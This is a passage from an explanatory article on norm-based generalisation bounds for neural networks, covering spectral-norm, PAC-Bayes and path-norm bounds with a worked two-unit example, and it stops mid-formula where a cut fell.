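# Norm-based generalisation bounds for neural networks, and what they explain about robustness and interpretability

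## What a norm-based generalisation bound says, and the three measures

A norm-based generalisation bound is a theorem that uses the size of a neural network's weights to put an upper limit on how much worse the trained network can do on new data than on its training data. Such bounds are part of statistical learning theory, which studies when good results on a sample carry over to cases outside it. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed function to every entry of the result. In most of the networks discussed below, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on the training examples. A norm is a single number that measures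 the size of a vector or matrix, and there are several ways to define one for a whole network.

The generalisation gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. The theory assumes that both kinds of data are drawn independently from the same unknown source. If a network makes no training errors, the gap equals its error on new data, which researchers estimate with a separate test set. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. A bound is called vacuous if it is too loose to be useful, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 300%, which is true of every network.

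### The random-label puzzle

Much of the modern interest in norms goes back to one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, with the random ones. The generalisation gap grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90, though the architecture, the number of weights and the training settings were the same.

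The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that fraction grew. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels without retuning.

These networks have far more weights than training examples. The small Inception has 33 weights per example, and a Wide ResNet has 179, according to conference slides by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017). Classical theory gives no useful guarantee in this case. Its standard measure of a class of classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. For a ReLU network with W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log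 W. Rakhlin (2019) notes in *Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that the resulting generalisation bound becomes vacuous once that figure exceeds the number of examples. A bound based only on the number of weights also can't distinguish the network that learned real photographs from the one that memorised noise, because both have the same number of weights.

A decade later the puzzle is still under discussion. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the proposed replacements for the classical theory, most of which appeal to a tendency of training to find "simple" solutions, leave a gap in the explanation that the classical theory filled with a theorem. Low norm is one kind of simplicity they discuss.

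### From the number of weights to their size

The alternative to counting weights predates the puzzle. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) calculated how many examples a network of threshold units needs before good training performance makes good test performance nearly certain. That number grows at least as fast as the number of weights, but practitioners in the 1990s were getting good results with much less data. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) offered the explanation that the size of the weights can matter more than their number.

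The conference version of 1996, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, contains the main theorem. It concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve between two fixed limits. Suppose that the magnitudes of the weights at each unit sum to at most A. Then a network with ℓ layers, n input coordinates and m training examples has a misclassification probability that exceeds a training-set estimate by an amount of order

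(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

where c is a constant and some logarithmic factors are left out. The number of units in a layer appears nowhere, so a layer may be as wide as one likes. The training-set estimate counts an example as correct only if the output has the right sign and is also some distance from zero. Bartlett's intuition was that small weights keep each sigmoid in the nearly straight part of its curve, where the network behaves much like a linear one. He also took the theorem as support for two habits of practitioners, weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and early stopping.

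The bound grows quickly with depth because the exponent on cA is 3 for two layers and 15 for five. If cA is 10, five layers bring a factor of 10^15. The theorem also does not cover ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) extended the approach to ReLU networks and to other norms, but Zhang and colleagues wrote that even these bounds did not seem to explain what they had observed. Bartlett had shown that a guarantee was possible without counting weights, but the theorem did not establish whether trained networks have weights small enough to benefit from one.

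### The standard bound, term by term

Most modern versions start from two notions. The first is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the answer is correct, and large when the correct class scores well above the others. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a single output f(x), the product of label and output serves as the margin.

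The other notion is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match noise. Take the m training inputs, attach a random sign σᵢ (plus or minus one) to each, and find the function in the class F that agrees best with those signs. Averaged over all draws of the signs, the agreement is

Rad(F) = average over σ of the largest value, for f in F, of (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

Rademacher complexity is close to a formal version of the random-label experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a class of ±1-valued classifiers can fit any labels, its Rademacher complexity is near 1, the maximum.

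The textbook bound, in the form that Tsilivis and Zou (2023) give in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, reads as follows for two classes. Choose a margin level γ and a small failure probability δ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in F satisfies

error on new data ≤ margin loss on the training data + (2/γ) · Rad(F) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

The margin loss counts 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each correct answer with margin above γ. For correct answers with smaller margins, it falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises to γ, so the margin loss is never smaller than the ordinary training error. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample. With 50,000 examples and δ at 1% it is about 0.02, which is rarely large enough to matter. The bound's usefulness therefore depends mainly on the middle term. If F contains every network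 of a given architecture, Rad(F) is about 1, and at γ = 1 the middle term alone is about 2. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Linear functions show how limiting a norm reduces that term. Let F hold all functions w·x whose weight vector has length at most B, and let every input have length at most R. For a given set of signs, the best w points along the signed sum Σ σᵢ xᵢ, and its agreement is B/m times the length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the inputs largely cancel, and the sum has an average length of at most R√m. Hence Rad(F) ≤ BR/√m, and the middle term is at most 2BR/(γ√m), which does not depend on the number of weights. With 50,000 examples, a value of 10 for BR/γ gives 0.09, and a value of 200 gives 1.8, which is vacuous. Bounds for deep networks replace B with a measure of the combined size of all the layers, and most of the technical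 work is finding a measure that does not grow too quickly with depth.

The bound depends on the norm B and the margin γ through their ratio, B/γ. Neither is informative alone, because doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles both without changing its predictions. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the norm alone can easily mislead. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, keeps falling as the outputs grow, so once the training error reaches zero, further training pushes the weights towards infinity. The raw norm of such a network mostly depends on when training stopped, so comparisons between networks should use the norm divided by the margin.

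The bound holds for every function in a class fixed before anyone looks at the data, but a trained network and its norm come afterwards. The standard fix is to prove the bound for a nested series of classes (norm at most 1, at most 2, at most 4 and so on), accept a slightly weaker guarantee for each, and use the one for the smallest class that contains the trained network. The theorem therefore concerns the whole class even when the norm plugged in comes from one network. Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise that the proof connects generalisation to the collection of functions this norm picks out, rather than to the individual network.

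### Three ways to measure a network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in input. Its value depends on how one measures the change in input. Papers in this literature often use either Euclidean distance or the max norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input vector. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so each layer multiplies the length of a change in its input by at most its spectral norm, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. The best-known bound of this family, from 2017, multiplies the product by a further correction for each layer.

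The path norm is calculated over whole paths through the network instead of layer by layer. A path runs from one input coordinate through one unit in each hidden layer to an output. The path norm is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along each path. For a network with one hidden layer, this is Σ |aᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖₁, where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their magnitudes and aᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight. The path norm also limits the Lipschitz constant, but with input changes measured in the max norm. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a wide range of architectures. A deep network has a huge number of paths, but the norm can be computed without listing them. In a plain ReLU network, it is the sum of the outputs when every weight is replaced with its absolute value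 and every input is set to one.

The third measure is the distance from initialisation, which is the size of the difference between the trained weights and the random weights that training began from. The starting weights can be large, but they don't depend on the training data, so they can't hold anything memorised from it. Measuring from the starting weights instead of from zero moves the centre of the ball of allowed weights, but a ball of a given radius has the same volume wherever it is centred.

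In very wide networks, the weights may move so little during training that the output is almost exactly linear in the movement. It is then close to the starting output plus the inner product of the movement with the gradient, which lists the output's sensitivity to each weight. This is called lazy training, and its opposite, in which the gradients change substantially during training, is called feature learning. In the lazy regime, the calculation for linear functions applies almost unchanged, with the gradient replacing the input x and the distance moved replacing B. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs measures how similar the inputs are, and is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK radius of a trained network is the radius of the ball around the starting weights that contains it. In the limit of infinite width, this radius becomes the norm that the kernel assigns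 to the learned function. Some bounds, including one in the University of Washington's lecture slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, need only the labels and the matrix of kernel values.

### A network with two units

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0.2. The second has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. The network computes

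f(x₁, x₂) = 0.2 · ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + ReLU(x₁).

The path norm is 0.2 × (3 + 4) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2.4. The spectral norm is about 5.04 for the first weight matrix and about 1.02 for the output layer, so their product is about 5.14. The function is piecewise linear, so its true Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. The function is steepest where both units are active. Its gradient there is 0.2 × (3, 4) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8), which has a Euclidean length of about 1.79.

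The product, 5.14, is much larger than 1.79 because it combines the worst case of each layer, even though no input produces both. The first layer stretches most along a direction that feeds the first unit, but the output layer gives that unit little weight.

Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Every hidden unit in a ReLU network has this rescaling symmetry. Dividing the incoming weights by 5 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 5 also leaves the function unchanged. For the distances in the table, we assume for illustration that training began with (3, 3) as the first unit's incoming weights and every other weight at its value in the original network.

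| First unit: incoming, outgoing | Lipschitz constant (Euclidean) | Path norm | Product of spectral norms | Distance from initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), 0.2 | 1.79 | 2.4 | 5.14 | 1.0 |
| (30, 40), 0.02 | 1.79 | 2.4 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8), 1 | 1.79 | 2.4 | 1.79 | 3.4 |

All three rows describe the same function. The path norm is the same in each because every path through the first unit is multiplied by the factor on the way in and divided by it on the way out. The product of spectral norms ranges from 1.79, which happens to be the exact Lipschitz constant, to 50, and further rescaling would raise it without limit. A bound built on this product can therefore be loose only because of how the weights are scaled. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro arrived at the path norm partly through this problem. If a layer's norm is defined as the largest sum of weight magnitudes entering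 any one unit, the product of those norms for the original network is 7 × 1.2 = 8.4. Rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming magnitudes sum to 1 lowers the product to 2.4, the path norm. Rescaling also affects training, because ordinary gradient descent takes different steps from each row of the table. *Path-SGD* (2015) introduced a training method whose steps do not depend on the choice of row.

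Although the path norm is invariant, it can overstate how steeply the output changes with the input. Changing the second unit's outgoing weight to −1 makes the two units partly cancel. The largest change in output per unit of input change, measured in the max norm, then falls from 2.4 to 1.4, but the path norm stays at 2.4 because it sums absolute values. Cancellation is sometimes the reason to distrust a large path norm. *Score-based generative models break the curse of dimensionality* (2024) gives the intuition that a network whose outputs depend on large cancellations is unlikely to generalise well.

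### What it would mean to explain generalisation

The claim that a norm "explains" why networks generalise can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most literal measure is whether the bound is numerically tight, meaning that its value for a trained network is not far above the network's test error. According to the University of Washington slides, bounds computed with real values are rarely below 1. A tight bound would certify the network's performance, but it would not necessarily explain why the norm is small.

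A weaker requirement is that the measure should order networks correctly, so that among networks which all fit their training data, the one with the lower value has the smaller gap. A vacuous bound could still meet this requirement, because dividing all its values by the same number doesn't change their order. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues were mostly interested in this requirement. They wanted a measure to be lower for true labels than for random ones, to fall when extra hidden units improve the test error, and to track the differences between training methods. Their results on the first criterion were encouraging. They trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Each of the four norm measures they tried, divided by the margin, was higher after training on random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. A count of the weights can't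 distinguish these cases, because it is the same for both. But it is much harder to distinguish two useful networks whose test errors differ by a few points.

The third sense is causal, meaning that lowering the norm while holding other things fixed should shrink the gap. A correlation across trained networks cannot establish this, because learning rate, training time and architecture may affect both the norm and the gap. Zhang and colleagues' table provides a crude intervention by reporting test accuracy with and without weight decay. In seven comparisons on CIFAR-10, adding weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.26 and +1.56 percentage points. They concluded that such explicit regularisation (any deliberate restraint on training meant to improve results on new data) is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap. This does not settle the causal question for norms,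 because weight decay can shrink the margin along with the weights, leaving their ratio unchanged. Training without any penalty may also already favour low-norm solutions, as Zhang and colleagues show it does for linear models.

### Robustness and readable structure

The same measures come up in discussions of two other properties of networks. One is adversarial robustness, which means keeping the correct answer under every input change up to a stated size, including changes that an adversary picks to cause a mistake. Suppose the two-unit network above answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.6. At the input (1, 0) the output is 1.6, which leaves a margin of 1.0. Since the Lipschitz constant is 1.79, no input change shorter than 1/1.79, or about 0.56, can alter the answer. Replacing the Lipschitz constant with the product of spectral norms gives a smaller guaranteed radius, about 0.19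 from the first row of the table and 0.02 from the second. A small norm relative to the margin therefore implies some robustness, but the second row shows that a large norm implies neither robustness nor its absence.

The second property is readable structure, meaning that the network has parts, such as units, directions or circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task together), whose role a person can state and test. Zhang and colleagues expected that a satisfying account of generalisation would "help to make neural networks more interpretable". A norm might be relevant because memorising labels one by one seems to take larger weights than capturing a regularity that covers many examples, and a person might recognise such a regularity inside the network. No theorem establishes this connection. A norm reduces the magnitudes of all the weights to one number, which does not specify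 how the weights are arranged. Sterkenburg and colleagues use a distinction, common in the philosophy of machine learning, between not understanding what a trained model has learned and not understanding how it came to learn it. They place the problem of generalisation closer to the second. Readable structure mainly concerns what the model has learned.

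## Bounds from the spectral norms of the layers

In a bound for deep networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms can replace the length of the weight vector, which is used in the bound for linear classifiers. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the best-known bound of this kind in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Most later work tries to remove its dependence on depth or width.

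### The bound and its terms

Take a ReLU network with L layers, weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and a width (the largest dimension of any layer, including the input) of h. Write sᵢ for the spectral norm of Wᵢ. There are m training examples, and every input has length at most R. For each layer, fix a reference matrix Mᵢ before looking at the data. Each row of Wᵢ holds the incoming weights of one unit. Let bᵢ be the sum, over the units of the layer, of the Euclidean length of that unit's row in Wᵢ − Mᵢ. The spectral complexity of the network is

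C = (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every margin level γ satisfy

error on new data ≤ margin loss on the training data + Õ( R·C / (γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ) / m) ),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The main term falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The number of classes does not appear.

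As in the linear case, dividing by γ cancels the effect of rescaling. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies C and every margin by 10, so their ratio stays the same.

The correction term measures each layer's distance from a reference matrix, which can be chosen to suit the network and need not be zero. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero matrices for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and identity matrices for a ResNet, whose layers add a small change to their input. A layer close to its reference has a small bᵢ, but the product still includes its full spectral norm.

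For the two-unit network of the previous section, with zero references, the rows of the first layer have lengths 5 and 1, so b₁ is 6. Multiplying the product of the spectral norms, 5.14, by the correction term, about 3.1, gives a complexity of 15.9. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the complexity rises to about 143, although the function is the same. The bound is thus sensitive to rescaling a single unit, though not to rescaling a whole layer and compensating in the next.

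### The covering argument

The proof measures the size of a class of networks by approximating it with a finite list. Each network's outputs on the m training inputs form a matrix. A cover at resolution ε is a list of such matrices such that every network in the class has an output matrix within distance ε of one on the list. If a short list is enough, the class contains few substantially different behaviours on these inputs, so it can't match many patterns of random signs, and its Rademacher complexity is small.

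Start with a single layer and a zero reference matrix. The layer multiplies the data matrix X by its weights, and the result is a weighted sum of simple matrices, each of which passes one input coordinate to one unit with a plus or minus sign. A result called Maurey's sparsification lemma replaces this long sum with a short average. Draw k of the simple matrices at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights in the sum. The average of the draws has an expected squared error of at most b²‖X‖²/k, where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of X. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so k = b²‖X‖²/ε² terms reach resolution ε. There are at most 2h² simple matrices to choose from, which gives at most (2h²)^k different averages. The logarithm of the list's length is therefore about

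(b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2h²).

The number of weights in the layer, at most h², appears only inside the logarithm.

The next layer receives an approximate input instead of the exact one. If the error so far is e, the next weight matrix magnifies it to at most s·e, the ReLU does not increase it, and the approximation of the new layer adds an error of its own. With three layers and resolutions ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the total error is at most

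s₂s₃ε₁ + s₃ε₂ + ε₃.

Each entry on the old list needs its own list of approximations for the new layer, so the lengths of the lists multiply, which means their logarithms add.

It remains to choose the resolutions. Early layers need a fine resolution because later layers magnify their errors, and late layers have to approximate larger data because earlier layers have magnified the input. Together these effects bring the spectral norms of all the other layers into each layer's contribution. If layer i receives a share αᵢ of the total permitted error ε, it adds

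(R√m · s₁⋯s_L)² · (bᵢ/sᵢ)² / (αᵢ²ε²)

to the logarithm of the list's length, up to the factor ln(2h²). The shares must sum to 1, and the total is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). The layers' contributions then add up to (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³, and the square root of this is the correction term in C. The unusual exponents in the theorem are the result of dividing the error among the layers in the best way.

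Dudley's entropy integral, a standard inequality, converts the lengths of the lists at all resolutions into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. To allow for a reference matrix Mᵢ, one shifts every entry on the layer's list by the matrix's contribution, which does not change the list's length. A grid of norm limits and margin levels then extends the result to networks whose norms are known only after training.

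The constants are large. For norm limits fixed in advance, the proof gives a main term of 72 · ln(2h) · ln(m) · RC/(γ√m). If RC/γ is only 10, the width is 1,000 and there are 50,000 examples, then RC/(γ√m) is 0.045, but the constant and logarithms raise the full term to about 265. The theorem therefore gives a vacuous bound for such a network, and is interesting mostly for which quantities it contains. Experiments are needed to test whether these quantities track the test errors of real networks.

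### How the product grows with depth

If every layer has spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten layers and more than a million for twenty. Even norms slightly above 1 give a large product over many layers. At 1.1 per layer, the product is 2.6 for ten layers and about 14,000 for a hundred.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that bᵢ/sᵢ is never below 1 when the reference matrices are zero, so the correction term is at least L^(3/2). For the ten layers above it is at least 31.6, so C exceeds 32,000. If R and γ are both 1, the main term stays above 1 until there are more than a billion training examples, even with the constants and logarithms left out.

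A large product doesn't loosen the bound if the margin is equally large. But the margin often grows less than the product, because the product combines the worst cases of all the layers, as it did in the two-unit network. A better proof generally can't remove the product if it uses only the norm of each layer. Golowich and colleagues constructed a loss function and data for which the Rademacher complexity of a norm-limited class is at least of order R·s₁⋯s_L/(γ√m), which strengthens a similar result by Bartlett and colleagues.

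### The same kind of bound from noisy weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by analysing how much random noise the weights can tolerate. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives guarantees for predictors drawn at random from a distribution. It uses a distribution P, called the prior, which is fixed before seeing the data, and a second distribution chosen after training, here the trained weights w plus random noise u. The theory bounds the generalisation gap of predictors drawn from the second distribution using its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

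The trained network itself has no noise, and the margin makes up the difference. Suppose that with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output on any permitted input by γ/4 or more. Keep only the draws for which this is true. In each of them the gap between two class scores changes by less than γ/2, so if the clean network makes a mistake, the noisy one has a margin below γ/2. In the other direction, a training example on which the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 has a margin of at most γ in the clean one. Together these facts give

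error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4·√((KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1)).

The next step is to find out how much noise the network can tolerate. Let Uᵢ be the noise in layer i, and suppose its spectral norm is at most sᵢ/L. The output then changes by at most

e · R · (s₁⋯s_L) · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖/sᵢ,

where ‖Uᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of the noise and e is about 2.718. The proof follows the error from layer to layer, much as the covering argument does. Each noisy layer magnifies the existing error by at most sᵢ(1 + 1/L), and L factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e.

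Now give every weight independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h·ln(4Lh)). One may assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β, because rescaling whole layers doesn't change a ReLU network's function. Requiring the output to change by at most γ/4 then allows a noise level of about

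σ = γ / (42 · L · R · β^(L−1) · √(h·ln(4Lh))).

If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same noise level, the KL divergence is at most the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ². A network that tolerates a lot of noise therefore has a small divergence. The prior can't depend on the trained network, so the proof repeats the calculation for a grid of values of β and combines the results.

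Write Fᵢ for the Frobenius norm of layer i, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Substituting σ gives a main term of order

(R · s₁⋯s_L / γ) · √( L²h·ln(Lh) · Σ (Fᵢ/sᵢ)² / m ).

This bound differs from the covering bound only in the correction. The product, the margin and the rate in m are the same. The width appears explicitly as √h, because the spectral norm of a random noise matrix grows with its size. When Neyshabur and colleagues first published this result, it was better than the covering bound for layers with many weights of similar size, because the preprint of the covering bound used the sum of the magnitudes of all weights. The revised covering bound uses the sum of row lengths instead. It is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, apart from logarithmic factors, and the two match when all units in a layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length. The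 PAC-Bayes proof is shorter, and its choice of noise is easy to modify.

### Reducing the dependence on depth

Before 2017, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had proved a bound that contained the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and did not depend explicitly on width, but it had an extra factor of 2^L. Their proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. Each removal multiplies the bound by the layer's Frobenius norm and by a factor of 2 for the ReLU.

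Golowich and colleagues reduced the 2^L to roughly √L. They apply an exponential function to the quantity inside the average, remove the layers as before, and take a logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L contributes only L·ln 2, and a suitable choice of scale reduces this to its square root. The Rademacher complexity is at most

(R/√m) · (√(2L·ln 2) + 1) · F₁·F₂⋯F_L.

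For ten layers, the factor multiplying the norms falls from 1,024 to 4.7.

This bound requires controlling every layer's Frobenius norm, which is a stronger condition than controlling its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm of an h × h matrix is between 1 and √h times its spectral norm, and it reaches √h times when the matrix stretches every direction equally. The table compares the bounds in two extreme cases, with every spectral norm and R/γ set to 1. It omits constants, logarithms and a factor of 1/√m from every entry.

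| Bound | One active unit in every layer | Every layer stretches all directions equally |
|---|---|---|
| Counting weights (VC dimension) | L·h | L·h |
| Covering numbers | L^(3/2) | L^(3/2)·h |
| PAC-Bayes | L^(3/2)·√h | L^(3/2)·h |
| Product of Frobenius norms | √L | √L·h^(L/2) |

In the right-hand column, the bound that counts weights is the best of the four. With ten layers of width 100, the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰, even though the product of the spectral norms is 1. Norm-based bounds improve on a weight count only if the trained matrices have some structure, such as a few dominant directions or many inactive units.

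Golowich and colleagues also removed the depth entirely under a further condition. Suppose the product of Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of spectral norms is at least Γ. The ratio of the two norms in each layer is at least 1, and these ratios multiply to at most M/Γ. Over a long run of layers, at least one ratio must then be close to 1, which means that the layer is close to rank one. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, multiplied by a fixed vector, and everything after it is a function of that number. The deep network therefore behaves almost like a shallow one followed by a function of one variable, and such functions add little complexity. The resulting bound has order

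(R·M/γ) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / m^(1/4).

The depth-free bound contains neither depth nor width, but it shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. It is smaller than the version with √L only when L exceeds roughly √m times the logarithm. With 50,000 examples, that means more than about 220 layers. Applying the same technique to the covering bound gives a rate of m^(−1/8) under Frobenius control, so halving that bound takes 256 times as many examples.

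Size-independence also requires M to stay fixed as layers are added. Golowich and colleagues call this restrictive in practice, because M is 2^L if each of the L layers has a Frobenius norm of 2.

### Spectral control alone depends on width

The covering bound includes row lengths and the PAC-Bayes bound includes Frobenius norms, so neither relies on spectral norms alone. An earlier lower bound by Golowich and colleagues suggested that spectral norms alone are not enough, but their construction used networks with several outputs and did not settle how many examples learning requires. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) settled the question for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

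Their measure of a class is its fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of high and low outputs with a fixed gap between them. No method can learn the class from fewer examples than this, up to constants, if it must work for every data source. Let the output weights have length at most a and the hidden matrix a spectral norm of at most s. With ReLU units and inputs of high enough dimension, networks of width h can produce every pattern with outputs at least ε above or below a threshold on about

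(a·s·R/ε)² · h

points. Doubling the width doubles the number of examples needed, although the spectral norms stay the same.

If the entries of an h × h matrix are chosen at random from +1/√h and −1/√h, the signs largely cancel, and the spectral norm stays below a constant however large h becomes. Replacing each entry with its absolute value makes every entry 1/√h, so nothing cancels and the spectral norm grows to √h. The Frobenius norm is √h both before and after the change, so it already reflects the size that the spectral norm of the original matrix leaves out. A ReLU can have a similar effect to taking absolute values on a layer's outputs, because its slope changes abruptly at zero.

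Vardi and colleagues prove that if the Frobenius norm of the hidden matrix is at most F, about (a·F·R/ε)² examples are enough at any width, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers every activation function that is zero at zero and has a bounded slope. They leave open how much a fixed input dimension, such as the number of pixels in a photograph, would reduce the number of examples needed.

Controlling the spectral norm gives a bound that does not depend on width if the activation function is smooth and its Taylor coefficients shrink fast enough, which is an exception to the negative result. The bound is large for the S-shaped error function because it contains exp((s·R)²), which is already about 8,100 when s·R is 3. Smoothed versions of the ReLU also meet the condition, but their bound grows without limit as they approach the ReLU.

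For deeper networks, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent guarantee that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others. This is consistent with the lower bound above, where the first layer is the hidden layer. The guarantee builds on a simpler class with norm limit B, for which the number of examples needed grows like 2 to the power B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A matching lower bound shows that exponential growth is unavoidable for that class. If the exponent were exactly B²/ε², a ratio B/ε of 5 would require about 33 million examples.

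### Convolution, low rank and uneven noise

Convolutional layers apply one small filter to many patches of the input. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, such a layer repeats the filter's weights in every row, so its Frobenius norm grows with the number of patches even though the filter stays the same. Vardi and colleagues show that spectral control is enough for a network with one convolutional hidden layer and a linear output. The number of examples needed is at most

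2 · O · (a·s·R/ε)²,

where O is the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 32 × 32 image covers 900 patches, but no pixel belongs to more than nine of them. The proof works because the spectral norm of the large matrix is never smaller than the length of the filter. With max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response, in place of the linear output, a factor of log h appears in the upper bound. Some such factor is necessary, because a matching construction requires it. These results concern a single convolutional layer, so they do not directly cover the deep image classifiers that motivated the subject.

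Low rank can also reduce the bounds. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and a layer of rank r has a Frobenius norm of at most √r times its spectral norm. In the right-hand column of the table, the covering and PAC-Bayes entries therefore fall from L^(3/2)·h to L^(3/2)·√(h·r), which is below the weight-counting entry when r is less than h/L. For ten layers of width 1,000, every layer would need a rank below 100, and the product of spectral norms would still have to be small enough relative to the margin. This calculation assumes exact low rank, but the PAC-Bayes bound needs only a small ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, so it also shrinks when layers have a few dominant directions and many weak ones.

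The PAC-Bayes proof described above gives every weight the same amount of noise. The weights that affect the output most therefore limit the noise for all of them, even if others could tolerate much more. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between weights. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how the network's output responds to changes in its weights, then choose the noise distribution that minimises the KL divergence while keeping the change in output within the margin. The matrix can be structured to suit the architecture, for example by making it low-rank or giving it the repeating pattern of a convolution.

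The framework yields several older PAC-Bayes bounds as special cases, and Yi and colleagues report bounds comparable to or tighter than existing ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. The framework also avoids estimating the spectral norm of a random matrix, the step that introduced the explicit √h into the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. The noise must still satisfy the same margin condition, and each tighter result depends on the structure assumed for the sensitivity matrix. The improvement is relative to other norm-based bounds, so even a much tighter bound can still be vacuous.

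## Bounds from the path norm

Rescaling a hidden unit can make a bound built from layer norms arbitrarily large, but it leaves the path norm unchanged. For a long time the path norm applied only to simple architectures. Extending it to modern image classifiers made it possible to test a path-norm bound on a large dataset.

### The path-lifting

Take every path from an input coordinate to an output, and multiply the weights along it. The list of all these products is the network's path-lifting, written Φ. The two-unit network of the first section has four paths:

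| Path | Product of weights |
|---|---|
| x₁ → unit 1 → output | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| x₂ → unit 1 → output | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| x₁ → unit 2 → output | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x₂ → unit 2 → output | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The path norm is the sum of the magnitudes of the entries, here 2.4.

For a given input, a path is on if every hidden unit along it has a positive output, and off if any of them outputs zero. The network's output is the sum, over the paths that are on, of the path's product times the input coordinate where the path starts. At the input (−1, 2), the first unit receives 5 and the second receives −1, so only the first unit's paths are on. The output is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1, which agrees with the ordinary calculation, 0.2 × 5. In general,

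f(x) = ⟨Φ, A(x)·x⟩,

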